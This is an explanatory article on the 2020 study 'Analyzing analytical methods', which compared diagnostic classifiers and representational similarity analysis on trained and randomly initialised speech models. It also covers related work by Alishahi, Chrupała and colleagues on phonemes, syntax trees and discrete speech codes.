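# Afra Alishahi and colleagues on testing interpretability methods: the 2020 study "Analyzing analytical methods"

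## Background: two ways to ask what a speech model has learned

*Analyzing analytical methods* (2020) compares diagnostic classifiers and representational similarity analysis (RSA), two common techniques for finding out what a neural network has learned. Grzegorz Chrupała, Bertrand Higy and Afra Alishahi, all at Tilburg University in the Netherlands, applied both techniques to three networks that process speech and to copies of those networks with random weights. In some settings the untrained copies scored almost as well as the trained networks, so the choice of technique could change the conclusion.

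Alishahi is a professor of computational linguistics who uses computational models to study language learning. In October 2018 Alishahi, Chrupała and Tal Linzen of Johns Hopkins University organised the first BlackboxNLP, a workshop on what happens inside neural networks that process language.

### Activations and phonemes

A speech network receives a recording as a sequence of short frames, each a list of numbers describing a few milliseconds of sound. Each layer combines the numbers it receives, using weights learned in training, and passes a new list to the next layer. These new numbers are the layer's activations, also called its representation of the input. Training adjusts the weights to improve the network's final output, such as a transcript. It doesn't assign meanings to the hundreds of numbers in between, so researchers have to work out afterwards what they represent.

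A phoneme is a speech sound that distinguishes words in a language, such as the /p/ and /b/ in "pat" and "bat". Phonemes are a natural thing to look for in a speech model because linguists have long had inventories of them to compare a network against. They are also hard to identify from the sound alone. Alishahi, Barking and Chrupała (2017), in *Encoding of phonology in a recurrent neural model of grounded speech*, describe a 1967 experiment on the syllables /di/ and /du/. Listeners easily noticed that the two /d/ sounds differed in isolation, but heard the same /d/ in the complete syllables. A network whose activations group the two /d/ sounds together has discarded an acoustic difference that doesn't matter for telling words apart.

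### Diagnostic classifiers

A diagnostic classifier, or probe, is a simple model that researchers train to predict some property, such as the phoneme being spoken, from another network's activations. The network under study is called the target model.

1. Play recordings to the target model, keeping its weights fixed, and store the activations of one layer.
2. Label the stored activations with the phoneme spoken at that moment. The timing comes from forced alignment, in which software matches a transcript to the recording and estimates where each phoneme begins and ends.
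3. Train a simple classifier on part of the labelled data. A common choice is logistic regression, which computes a weighted sum of the activations for each phoneme and converts the sums into probabilities.
4. Score the classifier on the data held out from training, then repeat the procedure for the other layers.

If the classifier predicts phonemes accurately, researchers usually infer that the layer encodes them. In *Probing Classifiers*, a review of the method, Belinkov (2021) found that researchers interpreted a good score as a sign of the representation's quality, of how readable the information is, or of how easily a classifier can extract it, often without defining these terms. Many took a poor score to mean that the information was absent or unusable.

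A probe's score also has to be compared with something. Belinkov imagines a probe that scores 87.8 and asks whether that is high or low. A weak comparison is the majority baseline, the score of a classifier that ignores the activations and always predicts the most frequent label. Beating it shows only that the activations carry some information about the label, and that information may have been just as easy to get from the raw recording.

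### Representational similarity analysis

Representational similarity analysis (RSA) comes from neuroscience, where researchers use it to compare patterns of brain activity with computational models. It tests whether inputs that are similar in a speech model's activations are also similar in a reference description, such as a phonemic transcription. Its basic form involves no training.

Chrupała and Alishahi (2019), in *Correlating neural and symbolic representations of language*, define RSA in general terms. It uses a set of inputs, two descriptions of them, and a similarity function for each description. Each description has a square table in which the cell in row *i* and column *j* holds the similarity of input *i* to input *j*. The RSA score is the correlation between the two tables, using only the cells above the diagonal, because the diagonal compares each input with itself and the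 lower half repeats the upper half.

Suppose the inputs are recordings of "pat", "bat", "bad" and "kid", which make six pairs. In the reference table, the similarity of two words is the share of positions at which they have the same phoneme. "Pat" and "bat" match in two of three positions, so their similarity is 0.67. For the activations, a common measure is the cosine of the angle between the two lists of numbers. The values below for two layers are invented.

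| Pair | Phonemic similarity | Similarity in layer A | Similarity in layer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| pat, bat | 0.67 | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| pat, bad | 0.33 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| pat, kid | 0.00 | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| bat, bad | 0.67 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| bat, kid | 0.00 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| bad, kid | 0.33 | 0.5 | 0.2 |

Pearson's correlation coefficient, *r*, is 1 when two columns rise together in a straight line and 0 when they have no linear relation. It is 0.98 between the phonemic column and layer A, and −0.14 between the phonemic column and layer B. One person might have said "pat" and "kid" and another "bat" and "bad", in which case layer B sorts the recordings mainly by voice.

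A diagnostic classifier could still do well on layer B if a few of the activations there track phonemes, because training can give those activations large weights and the rest small ones. The cosine, in contrast, is computed from all the activations. Chrupała and Alishahi note that a classifier may predict sentence length very accurately from a representation whose RSA score against length is low, because the representation also encodes much else. Nili, Wingfield and colleagues (2014) draw the same contrast for brain data in *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis*, where they explain that decoding detects information about categories chosen in advance, while RSA tests which distinctions a representation emphasises. RSA also works with any reference for which a similarity measure can be defined, including syntax trees, while a simple classifier needs simple labels.

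The results of representational similarity analysis also depend on how the similarities are correlated. Nili and colleagues recommend correlating their rank order, since they see little reason to expect a linear relation between a model and a brain. Chrupała and Alishahi used Pearson's *r* instead, and "Analyzing analytical methods" did the same.

### A phoneme study from 2017

The 2017 study by Alishahi and colleagues is a good example of accepted practice at the time. The model they studied had learned to match images with spoken descriptions, using synthetic speech and no phoneme labels. Its input was 13 mel-frequency cepstral coefficients (MFCCs) per frame, a standard numerical summary of the sound spectrum. A convolutional layer shortened the sequence. Five recurrent layers then processed it in order, each carrying information from one time step to the next, and an attention layer condensed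 the result into one vector for the whole utterance.

The researchers used forced alignment to cut the activations for 5,000 utterances into one slice per spoken phoneme, then averaged each slice to get one vector per layer. They trained logistic regression on two thirds of the data and tested it on the rest. Always guessing the most common phoneme gave an error rate of 89%. Logistic regression did much better than this with the MFCC input, and much better again with the recurrent layers. Decoding was best from recurrent layers 1 and 2 and then declined, though even recurrent layer 5 kept substantial phoneme information.

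The ABX discrimination test, which uses no classifier, supported the same conclusion. Each trial used three syllables, for example "be", "me" and "my". "Me" and "my" share a consonant, while "be" and "my" share nothing, so a trial counts as correct if the vector for "my" is closer to the one for "me" than to the one for "be". Guessing would be right half the time. Over 34,288 trials, accuracy was 0.72 on the MFCC input, 0.73 at the convolutional layer and 0.84 at recurrent layer 2, then fell to 0.75 at recurrent layer 5 and 0.67 for the final utterance vector.

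For each layer, Alishahi and colleagues also built a table of distances between phonemes and correlated it with the corresponding table for the MFCCs. This is RSA with the input as the reference. The correlations were strongest in the lower layers. They ran several analyses because each result depends on the classifier, clustering algorithm or similarity measure, so "any single experiment may be misleading".

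None of the analyses included an untrained copy of the network. The rise from 0.72 to 0.84 is evidence that something between the input and recurrent layer 2 makes phonemes easier to tell apart, but recurrent layers with random weights might produce part of that rise. In 2020, Chrupała and colleagues reviewed the earlier studies of phonemes in speech networks, including this one, and found none that reported phoneme classification from randomly initialised versions of the models it examined.

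### What untrained networks can score

An untrained baseline repeats the analysis on a copy of the target model that has random weights. The architecture, recordings and classifier stay the same, so the gap between the two scores estimates what training added.

Random weights scramble the input without necessarily destroying the information in it, and a classifier can learn to undo some of the scrambling. Engineers have long used this in reservoir computing, where they send a signal through a fixed random network and train only a small model on its output. They have applied the technique to speech recognition, among other tasks.

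Zhang and Bowman (2018), in *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does*, measured how large the effect is in networks that process text. They trained LSTMs, a type of recurrent network, on four tasks: predicting words, translating English into German, predicting adjacent sentences, and reproducing the input. They then froze the networks and trained classifiers to predict grammatical tags from the activations at each word. Each classifier had one hidden layer of 1,000 units. The tags came from a set of 45 parts of speech and a finer set of 1,327 CCG supertags, which describe how a word combines with others in its sentence. For comparison, they ran the same classifiers on LSTMs with random weights and computed a baseline that gives each word its most frequent tag.

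| Tags | Classifier training data | Word-only baseline | Untrained LSTM, layer 1 | Best trained LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | all | 89.9% | 93.7–93.8% | 97.0% |
| Part of speech | 1% | 81.8% | 74.5% | 94.8% |
| CCG supertags | all | 71.6% | 85.3–85.4% | 93.1% |
| CCG supertags | 1% | 62.3% | 60.9–62.0% | 83.9% |

With all the data, about 50,000 sentences, an untrained network scored within about three points of the best of the trained ones on parts of speech and eight on supertags. It even beat the networks trained to reproduce their input. With 1% of the data, it scored below the word-only baseline.

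Zhang and Bowman suspected that the classifiers were memorising which tags go with which combinations of words. A classifier with enough examples can do this if the activations at one word reveal which words are nearby. To test this, they trained classifiers to identify a neighbouring word from the activations, and these were more accurate with the untrained networks than with any trained one. The best trained networks kept less information about neighbouring words but still gave more accurate tag predictions, so training must have taught them something about grammar.

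Zhang and Bowman's comparison of layers bears on the 2017 phoneme study. In most of their trained networks, the lower layer was better for parts of speech, and the untrained networks had the same pattern. They concluded that the pattern might come from the architecture rather than from what each layer had learned. The same could be true of a peak at recurrent layers 1 and 2 in a speech network.

Researchers still probe speech models for phonemes, and recent work illustrates how much the starting point matters. Tanibata, Takahashi and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding When and Where Self-Supervised Speech Models Learn Phonemes and Prosodic Cues*, probed two speech models, HuBERT and wav2vec 2.0, at many points during training. In fully trained HuBERT, probes for phoneme identity and probes for the boundaries between phonemes both reached an F1 score of 0.76, where 1 is perfect. After only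 100 training steps, the identity score was about 0.18, while the two models already scored between 0.65 and 0.68 on boundaries. Further training therefore accounted for most of the final identity score but little of the boundary score. The tasks differ in difficulty and chance scores, so the two gains are not strictly comparable, but the final scores alone would not have shown the difference.

Sometimes probes score almost as well on an untrained network as on a trained one. *Interpreting GFlowNets for Drug Discovery* (2025) studied a network that generates molecules. Linear probes predicted drug-likeness with a score of 0.586 from the trained network and 0.581 from an untrained copy. Only the trained network could generate good molecules, so training had clearly had an effect that the probes did not detect.

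Méloux and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, explain why a probe should be compared with an untrained network rather than with random guessing. A probe may beat guessing because of structure already in the input, which an untrained network of the same architecture also receives. They therefore count only the trained model's improvement over the untrained one. This improvement can be small but still statistically clear. When they probed the small language model Pythia-160m for spatial information, its layers did only slightly better than the untrained baseline, but by the final layers the difference was far too consistent to be chance.

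### The call for evaluation

The 2018 BlackboxNLP workshop drew 75 submissions and more than 600 sign-ups. Zhang and Bowman published a short version of their work, *Language Modeling Teaches You More than Translation Does*, in its proceedings, and the organisers discussed the result in their report on the workshop. In *Analyzing and Interpreting Neural Networks for NLP*, Alishahi, Chrupała and Linzen (2019) wrote that a successful diagnostic classifier does not automatically prove that a network has learned to encode syntax, because the classifier itself may be doing the learning. By then, other researchers were designing control tasks to measure how much a probe can learn by itself.

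That objection does not apply to RSA without trained parameters, but this form of RSA still needs an untrained network as a baseline, because random networks can also preserve similarities among their inputs. For this reason, Chrupała and Alishahi reported RSA scores for both trained and randomly initialised networks in their 2019 experiments on arithmetic expressions.

In the workshop report, Alishahi and colleagues also found no consensus on how to evaluate analysis techniques, and called developing agreed methods "a major challenge for the field". In several submissions, researchers had checked only whether a technique's conclusions looked plausible and matched existing intuitions. Others had asked people to rate explanations of a network's decisions, but an explanation that a person finds reasonable may not describe what caused the decision. Alishahi and colleagues wanted rigorous quantitative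 tests as well.

That work continues. BlackboxNLP (2026) ran a Reproducibility Challenge for its ninth edition, in Budapest in October 2026. The challenge invited researchers to re-examine published results, including their "random and trivial baselines".

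## The 2020 experiment: two methods, three speech models, trained and untrained

Chrupała and colleagues presented their experiment at the annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics in July 2020. They compared trained with untrained networks, and activations at a single moment (local scope) with activations that summarise a whole utterance (global scope). Scope needed separate treatment because, as Chrupała (2021) explained in *Visually grounded models of spoken language*, researchers usually apply classifiers to single moments and RSA to whole utterances, so simply comparing the two methods would also have compared two scopes.

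### The three target models

| Target model | Architecture | Task | Training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer recogniser | Transformer | transcribing speech | LibriSpeech (audiobooks) |
| Image-matching model | recurrent | matching spoken captions to images | Flickr8K spoken captions |
| Recurrent recogniser | recurrent | transcribing speech | Flickr8K spoken captions |

In a Transformer, each layer can combine information from every time step of the recording. The researchers used a pretrained Transformer model from ESPnet, a toolkit for speech processing. The model has 12 Transformer layers in the part that processes the sound, and its word error rate was 2.6% on clean test recordings and 5.7% on harder ones. The researchers left its two convolutional layers out of the analysis because these produce up to 20,922 numbers per time step.

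The image-matching model does the same task as the model in the 2017 phoneme study and has a similar structure, but it learned from human rather than synthetic speech. It has four recurrent layers that read the sequence forwards and backwards. Training moves the vector for an utterance closer to the vector of the matching image than to those of other images.

These two models differ in architecture, task, training data and input features, so any of the four could explain a difference in their results. Chrupała and colleagues therefore built the recurrent recogniser as an intermediate case. It performs the same task as the Transformer, and its architecture and training data are as close as possible to those of the image-matching model. They designed it for comparison rather than accuracy, and its word error rate was 24.4%. The match is imperfect because its recurrent layers process their input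 only forwards. A bidirectional version did not fit in the memory of their graphics processor.

### The four analyses

Each method at each scope gives four analyses:

- The local classifier is a logistic regression that predicts the current phoneme from the activations at one time step.
- Local RSA takes pairs of time steps and correlates the cosine similarity of their activations with a reference value, 1 if the phonemes are the same and 0 if they differ.
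- The global classifier takes one vector for the whole utterance and predicts, for every phoneme in the inventory, whether it occurs anywhere in that utterance.
- Global RSA takes pairs of utterances and correlates the similarity of their vectors with the similarity of their phonemic transcriptions.

For the global analyses, the researchers had to pool the activations of all time steps into one vector. Mean pooling is a plain average. Attention-based pooling is a weighted average in which the weight of time step *t* depends on its activations **h**ₜ and a learned list of numbers **w**:

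αₜ = exp(**w** · **h**ₜ) / Σⱼ exp(**w** · **h**ⱼ)

For example, if an utterance had two time steps and **w** · **h** was 2 for one and 0 for the other, their weights would be 0.88 and 0.12. The researchers trained **w** to maximise the RSA score or minimise the classifier's error. RSA with attention-based pooling therefore has trainable parameters, unlike basic RSA.

To compare two transcriptions *a* and *b*, they used the Levenshtein or edit distance, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one string into the other:

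sim(*a*, *b*) = 1 − Levenshtein(*a*, *b*) / max(|*a*|, |*b*|)

Here |*a*| is the number of symbols in *a*. For example, "pat" becomes "spat" with one insertion, and the longer word has four phonemes, so the similarity is 1 − 1/4 = 0.75. The measure also depends on the order of the phonemes. "Cat" and "tack" contain the same three phonemes, so the correct output of the global classifier is the same for both. But turning one into the other takes two substitutions, so their similarity is only 1 − 2/3 = 0.33.

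The score for RSA is Pearson's *r*. For the classifiers it is relative error reduction, the share of the majority baseline's errors that the classifier avoids:

relative error reduction = (baseline error − classifier error) / baseline error

Suppose always guessing the most common phoneme is wrong 90% of the time and the classifier is wrong 36% of the time. The score is then (90 − 36) / 90 = 0.6. A score of 0 means no improvement on the baseline, and 1 means no errors. This scale differs from that of *r*, so a classifier score of 0.6 and an RSA score of 0.6 aren't equivalent. The two analyses can still be compared on whether each separates the trained network from the untrained one.

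The researchers trained the classifiers and the attention weights on half of the data and scored them on the other half, in three runs with different random starting values. They reported results from the training epoch that scored best on that second half, which probably makes the scores slightly too high for both trained and untrained networks. In local RSA, they used each time step in only one pair, because similarities that share a time step are not independent.

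### Results

Chrupała and colleagues plotted the scores of the trained and untrained versions of each model together, layer by layer. The table describes the gap between the two versions.

| Analysis | Transformer recogniser | Image-matching model | Recurrent recogniser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local classifier | clear | small | small |
| Local RSA | unclear, low scores | unclear, low scores | unclear, low scores |
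| Global classifier | clear | clear | clear |
| Global RSA | clear | clear | clear |

For the Transformer, every analysis except local RSA indicated a strong effect of training. In most of them, phonemes were encoded best in the layers just before the last.

In the image-matching model, most analyses suggested that recurrent layers 3 and 4 encoded phonemes best. The local classifier scored higher on the trained network than on the untrained one, but the scores were close at every layer. With global scope, the scores diverged from the first recurrent layer onward. The 2017 study had decoded phonemes best from layers 1 and 2 of five. Chrupała later acknowledged that studies of such models had been inconsistent about which layers encode phonemes best.

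The recurrent recogniser had the same overall pattern. Its global classifier scores were higher and rose more steeply from layer to layer, perhaps because transcription depends more directly on phonemes than image matching does. It performs the same task as the Transformer, but its local gap was small, like that of the image-matching model. The small gap is therefore more likely due to the recurrent architecture than to the task.

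Attention-based pooling gave more erratic results than the plain mean. The researchers attributed this to the attention weights, which are hard to train and need more careful tuning.

They suggested that the low scores of local RSA might come from the use of correlation. Two time steps picked at random usually contain different phonemes, so the reference value is nearly always 0, which limits how high the correlation can go. Suppose same-phoneme pairs have activations one standard deviation more similar than other pairs. Then *r* would be about 0.45 if half of the pairs had the same phoneme, but about 0.21 if only 5% did, even though the difference in similarity is the same. A low score from local RSA is therefore weak evidence that a layer does not encode phonemes. Cosine similarity also depends on everything else in the activations, which may lower the score further.

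### Visual similarity as a confound

Global RSA may be confounded in the image-matching model. People describe similar pictures with similar words, which have similar phonemes. A layer that represented only the content of the picture could therefore correlate with the transcriptions without encoding any speech sounds.

To check this, Chrupała and colleagues measured how much the activations helped to predict string similarity once visual similarity was already known. They fitted one regression with visual similarity alone and another that also included the similarity of the activations, then computed the coefficient of partial determination:

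*R*²(partial) = (error with visual similarity alone − error with both) / error with visual similarity alone

For example, if the error fell from 100 to 80, the coefficient would be 0.2. The activations of the top recurrent layers still contributed substantially, so visual similarity does not fully explain the correlation.

The check covers only visual similarity as measured by the image features, which came from ResNet-152, an image recognition network. It also does not rule out words as a confound. Two captions that contain "dog" share its phonemes, so a layer that identified whole words could do well on both global analyses without representing phonemes as separate units.

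### Why untrained recurrent networks score well

The local classifier scored substantially higher on the upper layers of the untrained recurrent networks than on the lower ones, but its scores were flat across the layers of the untrained Transformer. Random recurrent weights can therefore produce a rise in scores like the one in the 2017 study.

Chrupała and colleagues traced the difference to how the layers are connected. The activations of a recurrent layer at time *t* depend on two things:

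1. the activations of the layer below at time *t*;
2. the activations of the same layer at time *t* − 1, which in turn depend on earlier moments.

Even with random weights, each layer recombines the features below it and mixes in some of the recent past. Both effects could help a linear classifier identify phonemes. A few milliseconds of sound are often ambiguous without the sound around them. The image-matching model also processes the sound in reverse, so its activations contain some information about later sound too.

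An untrained Transformer has no such preference for neighbouring moments. Every layer combines all time steps, and with random weights the result is close to random, so more layers add no information about the current phoneme. The researchers called this explanation likely but did not test it, for instance by restricting an untrained Transformer to nearby time steps.

Newer Transformer models fit the account for phonemes but not for pitch. When Tanibata and colleagues probed HuBERT and wav2vec 2.0 after 100 training steps, they could identify phonemes best from the lowest Transformer layer, so depth brought no benefit. With more training, the best layer became the ninth of twelve in HuBERT and the seventh or eighth in wav2vec 2.0. But a Transformer that has learned almost nothing can evidently still pass on some properties of the sound. After the same 100 steps, a probe could already tell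 whether a speaker's pitch was high or low for that speaker, with an F1 score of about 0.74, compared with a final score of about 0.85.

Pooling has the opposite effect on an untrained recurrent network. Chrupała and colleagues found that averaging over time cancels out most of its activations, leaving a vector close to zero from which the global classifier can learn little. Trained activations do not cancel this way. As evidence, they plotted the standard deviations of the averaged vectors in the image-matching model, with and without training.

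### Recommendations and limits

From these results the researchers drew three recommendations, which they called tentative:

- Run every analysis on a randomly initialised copy of the target model as well. Most scores on the untrained networks were well above zero, and some were close to those of the trained ones.
- Don't rely on a single method, even a popular one. With the local classifier alone, they would have concluded that training has only a weak effect on how recurrent models encode phonemes.
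- Consider global methods as a complement to local classifiers, since their results were more consistent.

The abstract in the conference proceedings describes the global results as "more consistent and interpretable". The experiments support "more consistent", since both global analyses separated trained from untrained networks in all three models, but the researchers did not measure interpretability.

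Chrupała and colleagues admitted that they could not isolate every factor. A new task or dataset may require changes to the architecture, as with the recurrent recogniser. Changing the method can also change the property being analysed. Global RSA takes the order of phonemes into account, unlike the global classifier, so a disagreement between them might be due to that alone and not to the difference between classifiers and RSA. They planned to test more combinations of these factors.

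### Sensitivity to training as a criterion

Chrupała and colleagues proposed in advance that a good method should be sensitive to learning, with clearly separated scores for trained and untrained networks. The case for global methods rests partly on this criterion.

One objection is that phonemes may really be decodable from an untrained recurrent network. The researchers' explanation implies this, since recombined features and local context are real information about the current phoneme. If so, the local classifier's nearly equal scores for the trained and untrained networks are accurate, because they measure how well a linear model can read phonemes from a layer, wherever the information comes from. A method that produced a large gap would be misleading if people took its scores to measure the same thing.

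The criterion also presupposes that training has a large effect. When researchers don't know this, a small gap between trained and untrained models could mean either that the method is insensitive or that training changed little. Phoneme boundaries are an example of the second. In some image-matching models, activation peaks line up with phoneme boundaries. Khorrami and Räsänen (2021), in *Can phones, syllables, and words emerge as side-products of cross-situational audiovisual learning?*, found that this also happens to a large extent in untrained networks. In his survey, Chrupała took the result as evidence that network dynamics produce much of the alignment, and did not fault the method.

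The clear global gap between the trained and untrained recurrent models arises partly because averaging pushes the untrained activations towards zero, so it reflects more than what the trained network has learned about phonemes. Training might have changed the activations in some other way that keeps their averages further from zero. Small values may also still be informative, because a linear classifier can in principle compensate with large weights. The plotted standard deviations show that the averaged activations are small, but not how much phoneme information they have lost.

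The 2020 paper contains a partial reply. Chrupała and colleagues wrote that they used random networks to find out how training changes the encoded information, and a method whose results barely change with training is of limited use for that purpose. They recommended global methods as a complement to the local classifier and did not call its scores wrong. They also disclosed the averaging effect themselves. The gap persisted with attention-based pooling, which uses a weighted average. This provides some further support, although a weighted average can cancel activations too.

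This reply justifies using both scopes, but it doesn't establish that the global gap is the better measure of learning. The small local gap may accurately show that training adds little to what a linear classifier can read at a single moment. The large global gap concerns how much phoneme information remains in a summary of the utterance, so both can be true of the same network. Chrupała described the results similarly in the 2021 survey, writing that a local classifier can extract phonemes "with high accuracy" from an untrained model, but that pooled activations do not allow this.

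A baseline model trained on non-speech sounds avoids some of these difficulties. In *Tracking the emergence of linguistic structure in self-supervised models learning from speech*, de Heer Kloots, Bentum and colleagues (2026) studied six wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT models trained on 831 hours of Dutch speech. As a baseline, they used a wav2vec 2.0 model trained on 900 hours of non-speech sounds. Its weights are no longer random, so a gap between it and a speech model is better evidence of learning from speech in particular. In the wav2vec 2.0 model whose training they traced in detail, most linguistic scores began to exceed this baseline after about 10,000 training steps. Scores for parts of speech took about 25,000 steps, and those for grammatical links between words took about 50,000.

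For this work, de Heer Kloots and colleagues preferred measures of similarity and clustering to classifier accuracy. They cited earlier evidence that these measures are more sensitive to small differences between stages of training and follow changes in a model's performance more closely. Following performance is a better test of a measure than sensitivity alone, because a change in performance is independent evidence that the network has changed.

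## Other experiments by the same group on why analysis methods disagree

### Arithmetic with a known structure

An analysis method is easier to judge when researchers already know what a network has to represent, so Chrupała and Alishahi began their 2019 study with an artificial language of bracketed additions and subtractions. All results are modulo 10, so in ((6+2)−(3+7)), the left bracket gives 8, the right one gives 0, and the whole expression gives 8. The language has only 14 symbols, and every expression has exactly one syntax tree.

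They trained three networks, each using the same kind of LSTM encoder to read an expression symbol by symbol. The encoder's final activations represent the whole expression.

- The evaluation encoder learned to predict the value of the expression.
- The depth encoder learned to predict the depth of the syntax tree, which depends on how deeply the brackets are nested. It can ignore the digits.
- The prefix encoder learned to rewrite the expression with each operator first, so the example becomes (−(+62)(+37)). It needs the structure and the digits but can ignore the value.

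A good method should give scores that fit these requirements. Diagnostic regression, the version of a diagnostic classifier that predicts a number, did so for values. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.97 with the true values for the evaluation encoder, and close to zero for the other two encoders and an untrained one.

### Comparing whole trees

To compare entire syntax trees, Chrupała and Alishahi used a tree kernel, which counts the pieces that two trees have in common. A piece is any connected part of a tree, as long as it includes either all or none of the branches directly below each node. The tree for "the apple" has a noun phrase at the top, an article and a noun below it, and a word below each of those. It has six pieces:

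1. the article with "the";
2. the noun with "apple";
3. the noun phrase with its two branches but no words;
4. the same noun phrase with "the" filled in;
5. the same noun phrase with "apple" filled in;
6. the whole tree.

"The pear" shares pieces 1, 3 and 4. To keep large trees from getting high scores just because they have many pieces, the kernel *K* is normalised:

*K*′(*a*, *b*) = *K*(*a*, *b*) / √(*K*(*a*, *a*) · *K*(*b*, *b*))

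For these two phrases, the result is 3 / √(6 · 6) = 0.5. A parameter λ sets the weight of larger pieces. A piece built from *n* grammar rules has weight λⁿ, so all pieces count equally when λ = 1. When λ = 0.5, the whole tree for "the apple", which uses three rules, has a weight of one eighth. The similarity of the two phrases then rises to 0.59, because the pieces they share are small.

Basic RSA can correlate these similarities with those of the activations. Chrupała and Alishahi also introduced RSA-regress, a hybrid of RSA and a probe:

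1. Set aside 200 expressions as anchors.
2. Describe every other expression by its 200 similarities to the anchors, measured in the activations.
3. Describe it again by its 200 similarities to the anchors according to the tree kernel.
4. Train a linear regression to predict the second list from the first, and correlate its predictions with the true values on held-out data.

RSA-regress can learn to rely only on what is informative, as a probe can, and it works with any reference that has a similarity measure, as RSA does.

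The table gives the scores for tree depth and for whole trees with λ = 0.5. All are correlations.

| Encoder | Depth, diagnostic regression | Trees, RSA | Trees, RSA-regress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.80 | −0.33 | 0.63 |
| Evaluation | 0.70 | 0.01 | 0.61 |
| Depth | 1.00 | −0.06 | 0.87 |
| Prefix | 0.97 | 0.53 | 0.96 |

As expected, the prefix encoder scored highest on whole trees with both methods. The untrained encoder scored 0.80 on depth, which is high for a network that has learned nothing. Deep expressions tend to be long and have many brackets, and a random recurrent network can probably carry traces of this to its final activations. It can't do the arithmetic, which would explain why it scored only 0.01 on values.

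### When to subtract an untrained score

For RSA, Chrupała and Alishahi accept the difference between the trained and untrained scores as an estimate of the effect of learning. The prefix encoder's score rose from −0.33 before training to 0.53 after it. Because the untrained correlation was negative, the final score understates the change, and the difference, 0.53 − (−0.33) = 0.86, is a better estimate.

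Alishahi and colleagues say that, for regression, it is misleading to subtract the untrained encoder's score from the trained encoder's. With RSA-regress the difference is 0.96 − 0.63 = 0.33, which looks like a much smaller effect. But the regression learns new weights for each encoder, so it may predict the trees from the untrained activations in a completely different way than from the trained ones. The information that produced the 0.63 may not have survived training, in which case all the information that produced the 0.96 was learned.

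Small differences between scores are even harder to interpret near the maximum. On depth, the diagnostic score rises only from 0.80 to 0.97. This score is a correlation, and its square is the share of the variation that the predictions account for, so the unexplained share falls from 36% to 6%.

RSA scores are easier to compare because RSA applies the same fixed similarity measure to both encoders. Still, Chrupała and Alishahi's explanation for the negative score is incomplete. They point out that most expressions are similar according to the untrained activations and dissimilar according to the tree kernel. Pearson's *r* is unaffected by such differences in overall level, so something else must make expressions with similar trees less similar in the untrained activations. Until the cause is known, it is hard to tell how much of the 0.86 comes from learning about syntax.

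The evaluation encoder's RSA score for trees rose from −0.33 to 0.01 with training, while its RSA-regress score fell slightly. The apparent gain of 0.34 came from losing a negative correlation, and a final score of 0.01 is no evidence of a match with the trees. Chrupała and Alishahi recommend reporting plain RSA alongside RSA-regress and plotting the similarities themselves.

Their argument also applies to the local classifier in the 2020 experiment, whose scores for trained and untrained recurrent networks were close. The small gap doesn't prove that training changed little, because the classifier may have used different information in each network.

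In English, the best layers of BERT, a Transformer trained on text, scored 0.32 with RSA and 0.70 with RSA-regress. An untrained copy scored 0.14 and 0.53. Word counts, which don't record word order, scored 0.18 and 0.50, even though the researchers had removed the words from the trees. A high RSA-regress score can therefore come largely from vocabulary.

In *Wave to Syntax*, Shen, Alishahi and colleagues (2023) included the same word-count baseline when they applied RSA-regress and a tree-depth probe to speech models. Both methods detected a moderate amount of syntactic information, mostly in the middle layers. The comparison with word counts suggested that most of this information was tied to specific words rather than being abstract.

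### Four measures of discrete speech codes

The group returned to phonemes in *Discrete representations in neural models of spoken language* (Higy, Gelderloos and colleagues, 2021), which studied networks with a vector quantisation layer. At each time step, this layer replaces the activations with the nearest of a fixed set of learned prototypes, called a codebook. Each prototype has a number, its code, so an utterance becomes a sequence such as 17, 4, 4, 230. Earlier work had claimed that such codes correspond to phonemes or words.

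One of their two models was self-supervised; it learned from unlabelled recordings by reconstructing them. The other had the architecture of the 2020 image-matching model, with a quantisation layer after recurrent layer 1, 2 or 3. The codebooks had between 32 and 1,024 codes.

The study follows the 2020 recommendations: it has untrained baselines, several methods and both scopes. Higy and colleagues left out local RSA because it had seemed insensitive in 2020. They used four measures:

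- A diagnostic classifier predicts the current phoneme from the code at one time step.
- Normalised mutual information (NMI) measures, on a scale from 0 to 1, how much the code at one time step reduces uncertainty about the phoneme.
- RSA takes pairs of whole utterances and correlates the edit distance between their codes with the edit distance between their phonemes.
- ABX, the discrimination test from the 2017 phoneme study, here uses snippets of three phonemes, such as two recordings of "beg" and one of "bag", and compares the edit distances between their codes.

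The classifier and NMI gave very similar results, as theory predicts. With discrete codes, the classifier can only learn how often each phoneme occurs with each code, and NMI is calculated from the same frequencies.

For the image-matching model, the other measures gave different results. With the classifier and NMI, codes from layers 1 and 2 matched phonemes better than those from layer 3, and larger codebooks tended to score higher. With RSA, layer 3 was about as good as layer 2, medium-sized codebooks were best at layer 1, and untrained networks scored very badly. With ABX, the gap between trained and untrained networks was smaller, and codebook size mattered less. Even the best scores were moderate, about 0.3 for RSA and just above 0.25 for NMI, so the codes are not equivalent to phonemes.

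### The effect of short recordings

Unlike the other measures, ABX used short snippets instead of whole utterances. To find out whether this mattered, Higy and colleagues also ran RSA on snippets. They then correlated the ABX scores with both sets of RSA scores across versions of each model.

| Model | ABX and RSA on snippets | ABX and RSA on whole utterances |
|---|---|---|
| Image-matching | 0.93 | 0.16 |
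| Self-supervised | 0.92 | 0.93 |

For the image-matching model, most of the disagreement between ABX and RSA therefore came from the length of the recordings. The network had been trained on full sentences, so the researchers considered whether it might process snippets poorly. They ran it on whole utterances and then extracted the codes for each snippet, but the correlation with whole-utterance RSA was still only 0.14.

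The edit distance is the more likely cause. A snippet produces only a few codes, and with a codebook of 1,024, two snippets often have almost none in common. Most distances are then at or near the maximum, whether or not the phonemes are similar, which puts large codebooks at a disadvantage. For short segments, Higy and colleagues recommend a classifier or NMI instead, especially when comparing codebooks of different sizes.

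The self-supervised model had no such discrepancy. The researchers suggest this may be because its codes depend on a short stretch of sound, while the recurrent layers of the image-matching model build up a representation of the whole utterance.

### Extractable information and overall match

Higy and colleagues attribute the remaining disagreement to what they call purity. Information unrelated to phonemes lowers an RSA score but need not lower a classifier's accuracy.

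Suppose a codebook has a separate code for each combination of 32 phonemes and two speakers, all equally common. A classifier can learn which two codes stand for each phoneme and make no errors. NMI is 0.91, slightly below its maximum, because the codes also distinguish the speakers. But if both speakers say the same word, their code strings have no codes in common, so the edit distance is as large as for two unrelated words, which lowers the RSA score.

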